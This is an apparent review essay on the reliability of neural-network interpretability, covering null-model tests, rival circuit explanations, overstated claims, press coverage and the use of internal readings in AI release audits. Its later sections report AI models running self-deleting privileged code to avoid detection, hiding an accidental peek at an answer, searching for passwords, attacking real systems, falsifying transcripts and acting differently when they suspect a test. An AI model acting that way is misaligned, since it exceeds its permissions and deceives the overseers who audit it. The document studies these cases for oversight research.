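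The researchers agree that interpretability has deeper problems than multiple tests. They treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, which should give the same answers to a chosen set of questions. One question might be what the network outputs for a certain sentence, and another what it would output if a certain neuron were set to zero. An explanation's risk is its average error over these questions. Four things can then go wrong:

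- **Estimation error:** the sample is too small, and another 300 sentences would have given a different result.
- **Misspecification:** none of the explanations under consideration is any good. For example, the researcher looks for a single direction, but the network uses a circle.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations share the lowest risk, so the evidence can't single one out.
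- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures whether a probe can read sentiment and claims that the network uses it.

More data of the same kind reduces estimation error but does nothing about the other three.

### A test against random networks

To rule out results like the one from the random BERT, the researchers propose a formal version of the comparison that others had made for heat maps and sparse autoencoders:

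1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make B null models, which have the same architecture but lack the mechanism in question, for instance because their weights are random.
3. Apply the whole method to each null model, including training a new probe.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

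The added 1s include the trained network in the comparison group. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Suppose a probe for sentiment has an accuracy of 85% on a trained network and 80% on a random one, where guessing would give 50%. The probe beats guessing by 35 points on the trained network, but it beats guessing by 30 points even without any training of the network. The other 5 points may be a real effect of training, but one random network isn't enough to show this, because with B = 1 the p-value can't fall below 0.5.

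If 99 random networks average 80%, whether a score of 85% is significant depends on how much their scores vary. If they all score between 77% and 83%, p is 1/100. If 11 of them reach 85%, p is 12/100, and the difference could easily be luck.

Twenty null models are enough for only one test at the 5% level. A researcher who ran 240 tests with a Bonferroni correction would need a p-value of 1/4,800 or lower, which takes at least 4,799 null models. Scoring each network by its best result out of the 240, and testing only that score, would require fewer null models.

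The researchers tried the method on BERT, using 100 random versions of the network and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the gap grew in the later layers and a different probe might have found a larger one. With probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The researchers warn that the other layers still contain this information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

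They also re-examined a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that probes could predict a place's location from a model's activations for its name. For this test, the researchers kept the original word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised everything after them. From the word vectors alone, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. In the random networks, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes did somewhat better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance. The results support a weaker version of the claim, in which the layers add something to the map but much of it is already in the word vectors, which are themselves a product of training.

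### Which null model to use

Each kind of null model answers a different question, so a p-value means little unless the researcher reports which kind it came from.

| What the researcher randomises | What a clearly higher score on the original shows |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Training made the property easier to read |
| All the weights except the word vectors | The layers add to what the word vectors contain |
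| One block of layers | The result depends on what that block learned |
| The labels | The probe found a real relationship and didn't just fit noise |

A BERT with random weights would pass a test with shuffled labels, because its activations predict the real labels but not the shuffled ones. A researcher who ran only that test wouldn't discover that an untrained network's activations also predict the labels.

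Stricter null models keep more of the data's ordinary structure. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) examines models that represent genes as vectors, and calls the choice of null model one of its most consequential decisions. Its weakest null model scrambles the vectors. A much stricter one shuffles the labels that mark which genes regulate each other, but only among pairs of genes whose activity is about equally correlated. A biological model that had learned only which genes tend to be active together would outperform the weakest null model but not the stricter one.

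### Several explanations that pass

Even if a network beats every null model, several explanations of it may fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal units, A and B, both copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it. Disabling either unit leaves the output unchanged, so circuits containing only A, only B, or both are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied, and since swapping them doesn't change the network, nothing about the network could break the tie.

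Further interventions distinguish the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit containing both remains. Adding tests can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

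Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that passed their tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, these circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons, each of which passed every intervention test.

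As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had more than one explanation.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Some pairs differ only in what the output neuron would do with a combination of values that no input produces. Other pairs differ in where they place a neuron's threshold, which makes the neuron represent either "the inputs are not both 1" or "neither input is 1". That neuron has three levels of activation, for no 1s, one 1 and two 1s. The best description may be that it counts the 1s, but the method allowed only yes-or-no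 gates, so the disagreement about this neuron is partly due to misspecification.

The four algorithms that matched the same network are also closely related. All are versions of "at least one, but not both", and two use the same neurons and differ only in which values they negate. The difference in location is more substantial, because either of two neurons could represent "at least one".

### Causal abstraction on random networks

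Causal abstraction is a more demanding way to compare a network with an algorithm. Researchers choose a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace the activations that represent one variable with those from another run and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space.

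Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed that restriction. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough map can fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. The map can then in effect run the algorithm that researchers credit to the network, by recovering the input from the activations, computing the algorithm's answer, and choosing new activations that make the network give that answer.

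The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the researchers also ran experiments on random language models, using the name task from the circuit studies and an algorithm that checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted these models with 100% accuracy.

Two other results suggest ways to catch such a fit. A map tested by Sutter and colleagues failed on names that were not in its training data, so it had not learned a general rule. Linear maps were also much less prone to such a fit. On a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task.

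*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason to favour linear maps: later parts of a system can easily use linearly readable information. It also reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

Linear maps can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. It also has a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. Suppose the gender and number activations are (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman", and the model writes "are" when the number activation is positive. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the woman's sentence into the man's. The activations differ by 6/√2 along that direction, so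 the patch adds (3, 3). The result is (0, 2), so the model writes "are", and gender seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

This resembles the misleading patch in the three-neuron network described earlier, but here the patch changes the output through a direction the model normally uses, so a check for dormant neurons would miss it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful explanation must match the network under intervention, but that a match doesn't prove the explanation is faithful.

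### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this case when they consider whether interpretability needs unique explanations. As with the disputed patching directions, the answer depends partly on the purpose. Any reliable explanation is enough for prediction or control.

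This is a good defence as long as the explanations agree wherever somebody will rely on them. In the example of units A and B, the circuit containing only A predicts the output perfectly in normal use. But an engineer who trusted that circuit and disabled A to stop the output would fail, because B would still produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, which here means saying that either unit is enough to produce the output.

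Rival circuits may also all be real parts of one redundant mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, although the circuits had looked specialised for rare or common tokens. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

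Their result doesn't hold for every set of conflicting diagrams. The circuits Mahale found for the name task were not interchangeable in this way, perhaps because Mahale varied the method of analysis as well as the prompts.

Researchers should expect rival circuits in large networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few connections in common can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some must produce nearly the same result. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, these small differences don't change the answer.

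The proof doesn't show how often researchers will meet such rivals in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured this by testing every subset of neurons within selected groups, in three families of pretrained language models. Rivals were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

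## How readers, authors and the press come to overstate findings

Competing circuits and probes that succeed by chance are faults in the evidence itself. A sound finding can also be overstated after the experiment, when its authors describe it too strongly, a headline oversimplifies it or a reader takes a figure to show more than it does. Pictures could plausibly lead people to overstate findings because they look like direct observations, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

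### Brain scans and credibility

In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel published three experiments with 156, 128 and 108 students. In the first, students read short invented news articles with faulty arguments, such as that watching television must help with arithmetic because both activate the same part of the brain. They rated the reasoning higher on a four-point scale when the article came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. In the third, students read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans, and those who saw it with a scan agreed more with its conclusion.

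Robert Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this result but couldn't reproduce it. They then repeated the third experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people and published the results in 2013. When they combined their data with the original data, a brain scan raised ratings by about 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a margin of error that reached down to zero. The same year, Martha Farah and Cayce Hook pointed out that the scans in the earlier experiments, unlike the bar charts, showed where in the brain the activity was, so the students may have had a good reason to find the scans more informative.

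The evidence that words can mislead has held up better. Also in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 people without training, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts to rate explanations of psychological findings. Adding an irrelevant statement about the brain made the explanations more satisfying to the first two groups, but not to the experts. In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same effect, and adding brain images made no further difference.

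These results make it unlikely that a picture adds much credibility just by being there. They are less reassuring about interpretability figures. The scans in these experiments were mostly decoration, and a reader could judge the argument without them, whereas a UMAP plot or a circuit diagram is often a large part of the argument. Someone who misreads the distances in a UMAP plot will reach the wrong conclusion even if the plot has no special power to persuade.

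### People who use explanation tools

Studies of people working with machine-learning explanations are more directly relevant. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists exploring a model that predicted people's incomes, then surveyed 197 more. The participants used one of two standard tools that produce charts, either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which draws a separate curve for the effect of each feature.

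The researchers had planted faults in the data. For some high earners, they replaced their age with the average, 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at that age. One participant noticed the spike in the chart and couldn't explain it, but accepted it because the chart showed it so clearly. The researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed.

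A simple explanation can also distract people from a mistake. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model combined its inputs, while others saw only its prediction. Seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict what it would do, but it made them worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded participants.

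Explanations do not always increase trust. In the dog-breed study described earlier, heat maps lowered the median rating of a defective classifier from 4 to 3. That study and the two above tested whether people could judge a model. None used activation plots, panels of sparse autoencoder features or attribution graphs, so they don't show how much an experienced auditor would over-trust those figures. But Kaur's participants were professionals using tools made for their own work, so expertise may not be enough to prevent over-trust.

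### An audit of 186 claims

Readers can also overstate a finding because its authors did so first. To measure how often this might happen, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. The papers date from 2021 to 2026 and include preprints and papers from major conferences and their workshops. Each claim received two scores from 1 to 3.

The first score depends on the method. Observing a network, for example with a probe, scores 1, and intervening on it scores 2. A method scores 3 if it can show what would have happened on a particular input, or that no other mechanism could explain the result. The second score depends on the wording of the claim. "Predicts" and "correlates with" score 1, "mediates" and "causally affects" score 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" score 3. The gap is the wording score minus the method score, or zero if that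 is negative. If researchers train a probe to recognise the past tense and write that the model "encodes" tense, the gap is 2.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the scoring. It read the papers, copied out the claims and scored them using a codebook and worked examples. The human researchers defined the scores, reviewed the worked examples and had 43 claims checked against the original papers. Of these, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

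One claim had no valid method score. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap (46.5%), 76 had a gap of 1 (41.1%) and 23 had a gap of 2 (12.4%). The wording of 53.5% of the claims could therefore suggest more than the method supports, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason, because the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% in the rest of the text. It varied more between types of paper:

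| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating knowledge in a model | 3 | 50% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied or production work | 7 | 35% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |

Some of these groups are very small, and the researchers didn't use a formal sampling scheme to choose the papers. The researchers suggest that applied papers do better because they describe how well a system performs, and so need verbs like "encodes" less often.

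The scores are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Seven AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, scored all the claims again from fixed instructions. All seven agreed on whether there was a gap for only 47.8% of the claims. Their agreement on the wording score was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the researchers' preset target of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of the claims, almost 12 percentage points fewer than in the first round. Joshi and colleagues say they expected a difference because the first round had involved repeated refinement, search tools and human oversight.

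They describe 47% to 54% as the robust range. The lower figure comes from discounting 12 gaps that rested only on conventional wording, such as writing "the circuit" for the circuit the authors had found. But if the range is meant to cover uncertainty in the scoring, it is too narrow, because the same model's second result lies outside it.

Joshi and colleagues also deliberately ignored hedges in the audit, so "may encode" received the same score as "encodes". They wanted to measure what somebody skimming an abstract, or a policymaker citing it, could take away.

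The audit attributes the gaps to the field's unsettled terminology and says that nobody should cite it as evidence of unreliable findings. One of the audited papers claims to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its results. The audit's own terminology is also unsettled. Its closing checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, although the codebook gives "encodes" the highest score. The claim about tense therefore has a gap of 2 under the codebook and no gap under the checklist.

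Still, the audit didn't test this explanation. It compared wording with methods, so it would have found the same gaps even if every finding had been wrong. Some of the wording also looks like a choice. One paper describes a model as "storing" facts, though its authors knew the more accurate word and elsewhere describe the same components as "mediating" the model's factual predictions.

### Essays, company websites and peer review

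Joshi and colleagues broke down their results by type of paper and by where each claim appeared, but not by whether the paper had passed peer review, so their results don't show whether reviewers restrain this kind of language. Even if they do, much of the field's most influential work has not gone through ordinary review.

*Zoom In* appeared in *Distill*, an online journal known for its interactive figures, as part of an experimental series of invited articles. Its editors stopped publishing in 2021 and wrote that most articles of this kind would probably be self-published in the future. Anthropic now publishes its longest interpretability papers, including those on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, on its own website. Cammarata's essay is on a Goodfire site. When a company hosts its own researchers' work, no independent editor decides whether an article needs a correction.

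Outsiders can't always repeat the work. In an otherwise friendly reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters regrets that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to the leading labs' models, because those models' designs are secret. Outsiders can't reproduce the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku for the same reason, although Anthropic later released software that traces circuits in open models.

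Repeating someone else's experiment also does little for a researcher's career, because conferences mostly reward new methods and results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge gives replications an outlet, but evidence about whether a result holds up remains scattered. For their 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues searched citations, forum posts, authors' retrospectives and bug reports on published code.

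There is still a good case for fast, informal publication. Makelov and colleagues released their argument about misleading patches as a preprint in November 2023, and Wu and colleagues replied in January 2024. The same exchange could have taken a year through formal channels. Google DeepMind's team reported its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in a blog post, whereas researchers often leave such negative results unpublished. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper on Anthropic's own site, includes comments and replications by outside researchers, which few journals print alongside papers.

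Peer review doesn't guarantee much. The two contradictory explanations of how networks learn group operations both passed it. Cammarata's correction might also have struggled to pass, because few conferences would accept an informal essay that takes 65 minutes to read. If it had been rejected, the misreading of the cat-and-car neuron would have stood for longer.

The main problem in Cammarata's case was that he published the essay on 15 October 2026, before his colleagues' technical paper came out in November. Journalists covered the claim in the weeks between, when most of the systematic evidence was not yet available.

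### From the essay to the headlines

The essay's wording gave journalists some encouragement to overstate its findings. Its title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is unhedged, and its subtitle reads "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", although the same page twice describes the essay as a working hypothesis. The overall estimate that Cammarata had restored for his early reviewers was in a headline by the next morning.

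On 16 October, DeepTech深科技 announced in the headline of *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) that the functions of 90% of neurons can be explained. Cammarata's 90% is a preliminary estimate, for one language model, of the share of poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) that have one main job. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side. Cammarata considers 96% to 98% of poles understood. The headline kept the 90% figure but applied it to a different quantity, and dropped the words "preliminary" and "roughly".

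That evening Leiphone (雷峰网) published its own account, under a headline stating that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. This is a much larger change, because the essay gives 99% to 100% for the last layer of one improved image network, and the headline applied the figure to AI in general. The article itself describes the experiments on image networks at length, so anyone who read past the headline had a good chance of noticing the difference.

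MIT Technology Review followed on 19 October with a headline about an "explosive claim". According to *Media Monitor*, the story included one researcher who considered the essay a major moment in the history of science, three sceptics, and Cammarata's own statement that the good news was not a full solution. It linked the excitement to that summer, when swarms of AI agents had escaped their developers' control and the industry was looking for better oversight.

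The next day, a headline in the UK edition of the International Business Times described Cammarata as having helped to "prove" that AI was a tangled black box. *Zoom In* had offered superposition only as a hypothesis. This exaggeration made the reversal look more dramatic, although the subheading reported Neel Nanda's objection that the new claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Later coverage was more careful. In South Africa, van Rooyen (2026) reported on 6 November in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that local experts considered the findings unverified.

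In most of these cases, the caveats were only a few lines below the headline. A long popular account can include them too, as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* did in 2023. It opens by saying that nobody can look inside an AI, then exclaims "Until now!", although the paper it describes had studied a model with a single layer. Further down, it stresses how simple that model was and explains why larger ones would be harder. It also says that one feature "represents God", but adds that the same feature makes the model more likely to write "-zilla". The article as a whole describes the research fairly, but readers who stop after the opening see only the claim of a breakthrough.

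### A buyer's interest

The same research also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The headline describes Goodfire as decoding how AI "thinks", but the summary below it presents this only as the aim of the company's technology.

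The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about a possible acquisition or partnership. The talks began before the essay came out, so neither the essay nor its reception can have started them, though it would be easy to assume that the essay's headlines led to the multibillion-dollar offer. Altman may have known about the research earlier, or become interested in it as the talks went on.

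The price OpenAI considered is not evidence that Cammarata is right. A buyer might want Goodfire for its staff, software or customers, and might pay for research with only a modest chance of success. Goodfire's commercial interest does not show that he is wrong, but it makes independent tests more valuable, because a company whose business is reading networks benefits from the claim that they are readable. The comparison of 23 open models by inneratom-ai is one such test.

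The relationship between the two companies also matters to anyone who relies on Goodfire's judgement of OpenAI's models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from the inside. The protocols for these assessments include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

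### How corrections reach readers

Retraction would have been the wrong remedy for *Zoom In*, because Cammarata disputes its interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron, not its observations. A correction notice would suit a case like this better, but Cammarata's essay doesn't show what the paper's other five authors would agree to include.

Other well-known claims in the field have changed through reanalysis or in the authors' own later work, as when Heap and colleagues narrowed the claims in their paper on random networks. Such corrections can be more informative than a retraction notice, which may give only a sentence or two of explanation.

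Corrections are also easy to miss. Revising a preprint doesn't change the papers that have already cited it, and the earlier versions usually stay online. An audit report could still cite Heap and colleagues for the broader claim in their first title, and the citation would lead to a real document. To find out whether the authors still hold that view, a reader has to look for the latest version and then search separately for replies on blogs and forums.

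## Internal inspections in deployment and audit decisions

AI companies usually publish a system card with each model they release, a long report on the model's abilities and its behavior in tests. Anthropic's cards have included measurements of activations since 2025, which makes them a useful public record of how internal inspections are used in release decisions.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

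Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion, for instance by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions while it worked. According to Henry's (2026) summary in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the steered model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering with random directions had no such effect.

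This is probably the best-known case of an internal inspection changing how people read a safety test, and it has been exaggerated in the retelling. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team, gives the misconduct rate as roughly 8% and describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. The 8% comes from the most extreme settings. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and noted that even at its worst the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, whose rate was about 11%. The steering experiment can't distinguish between these two accounts, because both predict more misconduct when the model's suspicion of being tested is weaker.

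### Readings from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview relies heavily on an activation verbalizer, a language model that turns an activation vector into a plain English description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the verbalizer is trained. A second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and both models are trained to bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative as it went on. Anthropic had already used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

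For Mythos Preview, the researchers applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies in simulated conversations, after removing those that openly mentioned evaluation. They found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. Some unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations and in more than half of investigations, which can each include several conversations. The figure for investigations was higher partly because some ended with open talk about testing. A summary of the same readings could therefore report awareness in about 8% of cases or in most of them, depending on the unit counted.

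As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at the company and found unspoken awareness in only seven. But those sessions were mostly less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic says the verbalizer might raise more false alarms in high-stakes real use. A detector can respond to the kind of conversation instead of the model's view of it, which is the problem Devbunova found with benchmark formats.

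A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The card presents four example conversations that both methods flagged. Their agreement makes those four more convincing, but it can't show how accurate either method is where they disagree.

The researchers also suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This result matters more for a release decision than how often the model suspected a test, because it measures how much the model's good behaviour depended on that suspicion. Anthropic judged the rate of awareness low enough, alongside its other evidence, to remain confident in its assessment.

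### Features that look like guilt

Anthropic also examined cases in which the model misbehaved. In one, an early version lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to inject code that would run with extra privileges and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. Features labelled as strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it did so, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". In another, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task during a careless database search. No worrying features were active during the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion.

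In the second case, the internal evidence helped by supporting the view that the model deliberately concealed an accidental search. But the model's writing was also evidence. It had written that its estimate should look "tight but not implausibly tight", and in the first case it had called its own method "sneaky".

Feature labels are less reliable than they look in a figure. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers collected ten groups of features that seemed alike from their top-activating examples, although only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the top examples and 0.355 when it also saw which words each feature promoted and which later features it fed. In a blackmail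 scenario, several features appeared to represent desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit blackmail when strengthened. The others seemed to represent talking about desperation.

A feature that affects behaviour can still be hard to interpret. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was involved when Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords it had no right to use. Suppressing the feature made the model continue by ordinary means, as though it hadn't thought of searching for passwords. Strengthening it moderately also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the act and the fact that it is wrong. A monitor that treated every increase in this feature as an increase in danger would therefore sometimes raise an alarm when the model was about to refuse.

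The researchers had less success explaining where such behaviour came from. Some kinds of misconduct increased in later stages of training, but the researchers couldn't tie the increase to particular features. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples that rewarded closely related behaviour.

### How much the readings weigh in a release

Anthropic continued the practice in later cards. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that internal analyses indicated the model was aware that these were transgressions. Anthropic released it anyway, having found its overall behaviour roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model spoke significantly more often than earlier models about being tested.

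Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic. Their card uses a new measure in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which came from a different test.

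cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap. If the awareness made the model behave better in 43% of the tests, its scores overstate how well it will behave in use, whereas a model that merely wrote a more cautious introduction would pose much less of a problem. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than a steering experiment.

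Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how the models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Internal readings are only part of the fourth argument, because the assessment also includes behavioural tests. The company lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The four arguments are also not fully independent, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the assessments of those models would have caught a problem.

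The company did raise its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", but it gave a different reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, refers to the discussion in the August report and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which the company's models had attacked real computer systems. The estimate for the 5.2 models stayed at "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that the company gathers a lot of data for such decisions "and then we vibe".

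### Investigating incidents after the fact

In the incidents behind the new rating, four Claude models gained access to real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In the worst, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have believed this. It later withdrew the claim and said it shouldn't have inferred so much about the model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

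The change rested mainly on experiments that anyone able to run the model could do. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, and it mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. It was much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single results from the incident without the preceding context. The internal analyses contributed less, and only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements sometimes didn't match its internal state or were more confident than that state. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

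The company has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate these incidents for at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. METR had less time and access when it investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Henry reports that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". Someone at OpenAI may still have examined the model's internals, but METR's published conclusions don't use them. That was a real limitation because the agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts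 it evaluated.

Such cases have changed research priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the Anthropic team's move from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring models for misconduct they don't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. One reason for the change is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text may see less of what matters.

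### Searching for planted behaviour

An incident shows only that an audit missed something. Auditing games can measure how often audits work, because one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group has to find it without being told what it is.

The first prominent auditing game used the model whose hidden goal was to please flawed reward models, the same one Anthropic later examined with attribution graphs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. The game can't show how much access to the model's internals contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, which contained documents about the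 biases the model had learned to exploit.

AI agents have since taken over the auditors' role, so researchers can repeat a game many times. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the same hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with activation verbalizers did better than agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without the model's training data.

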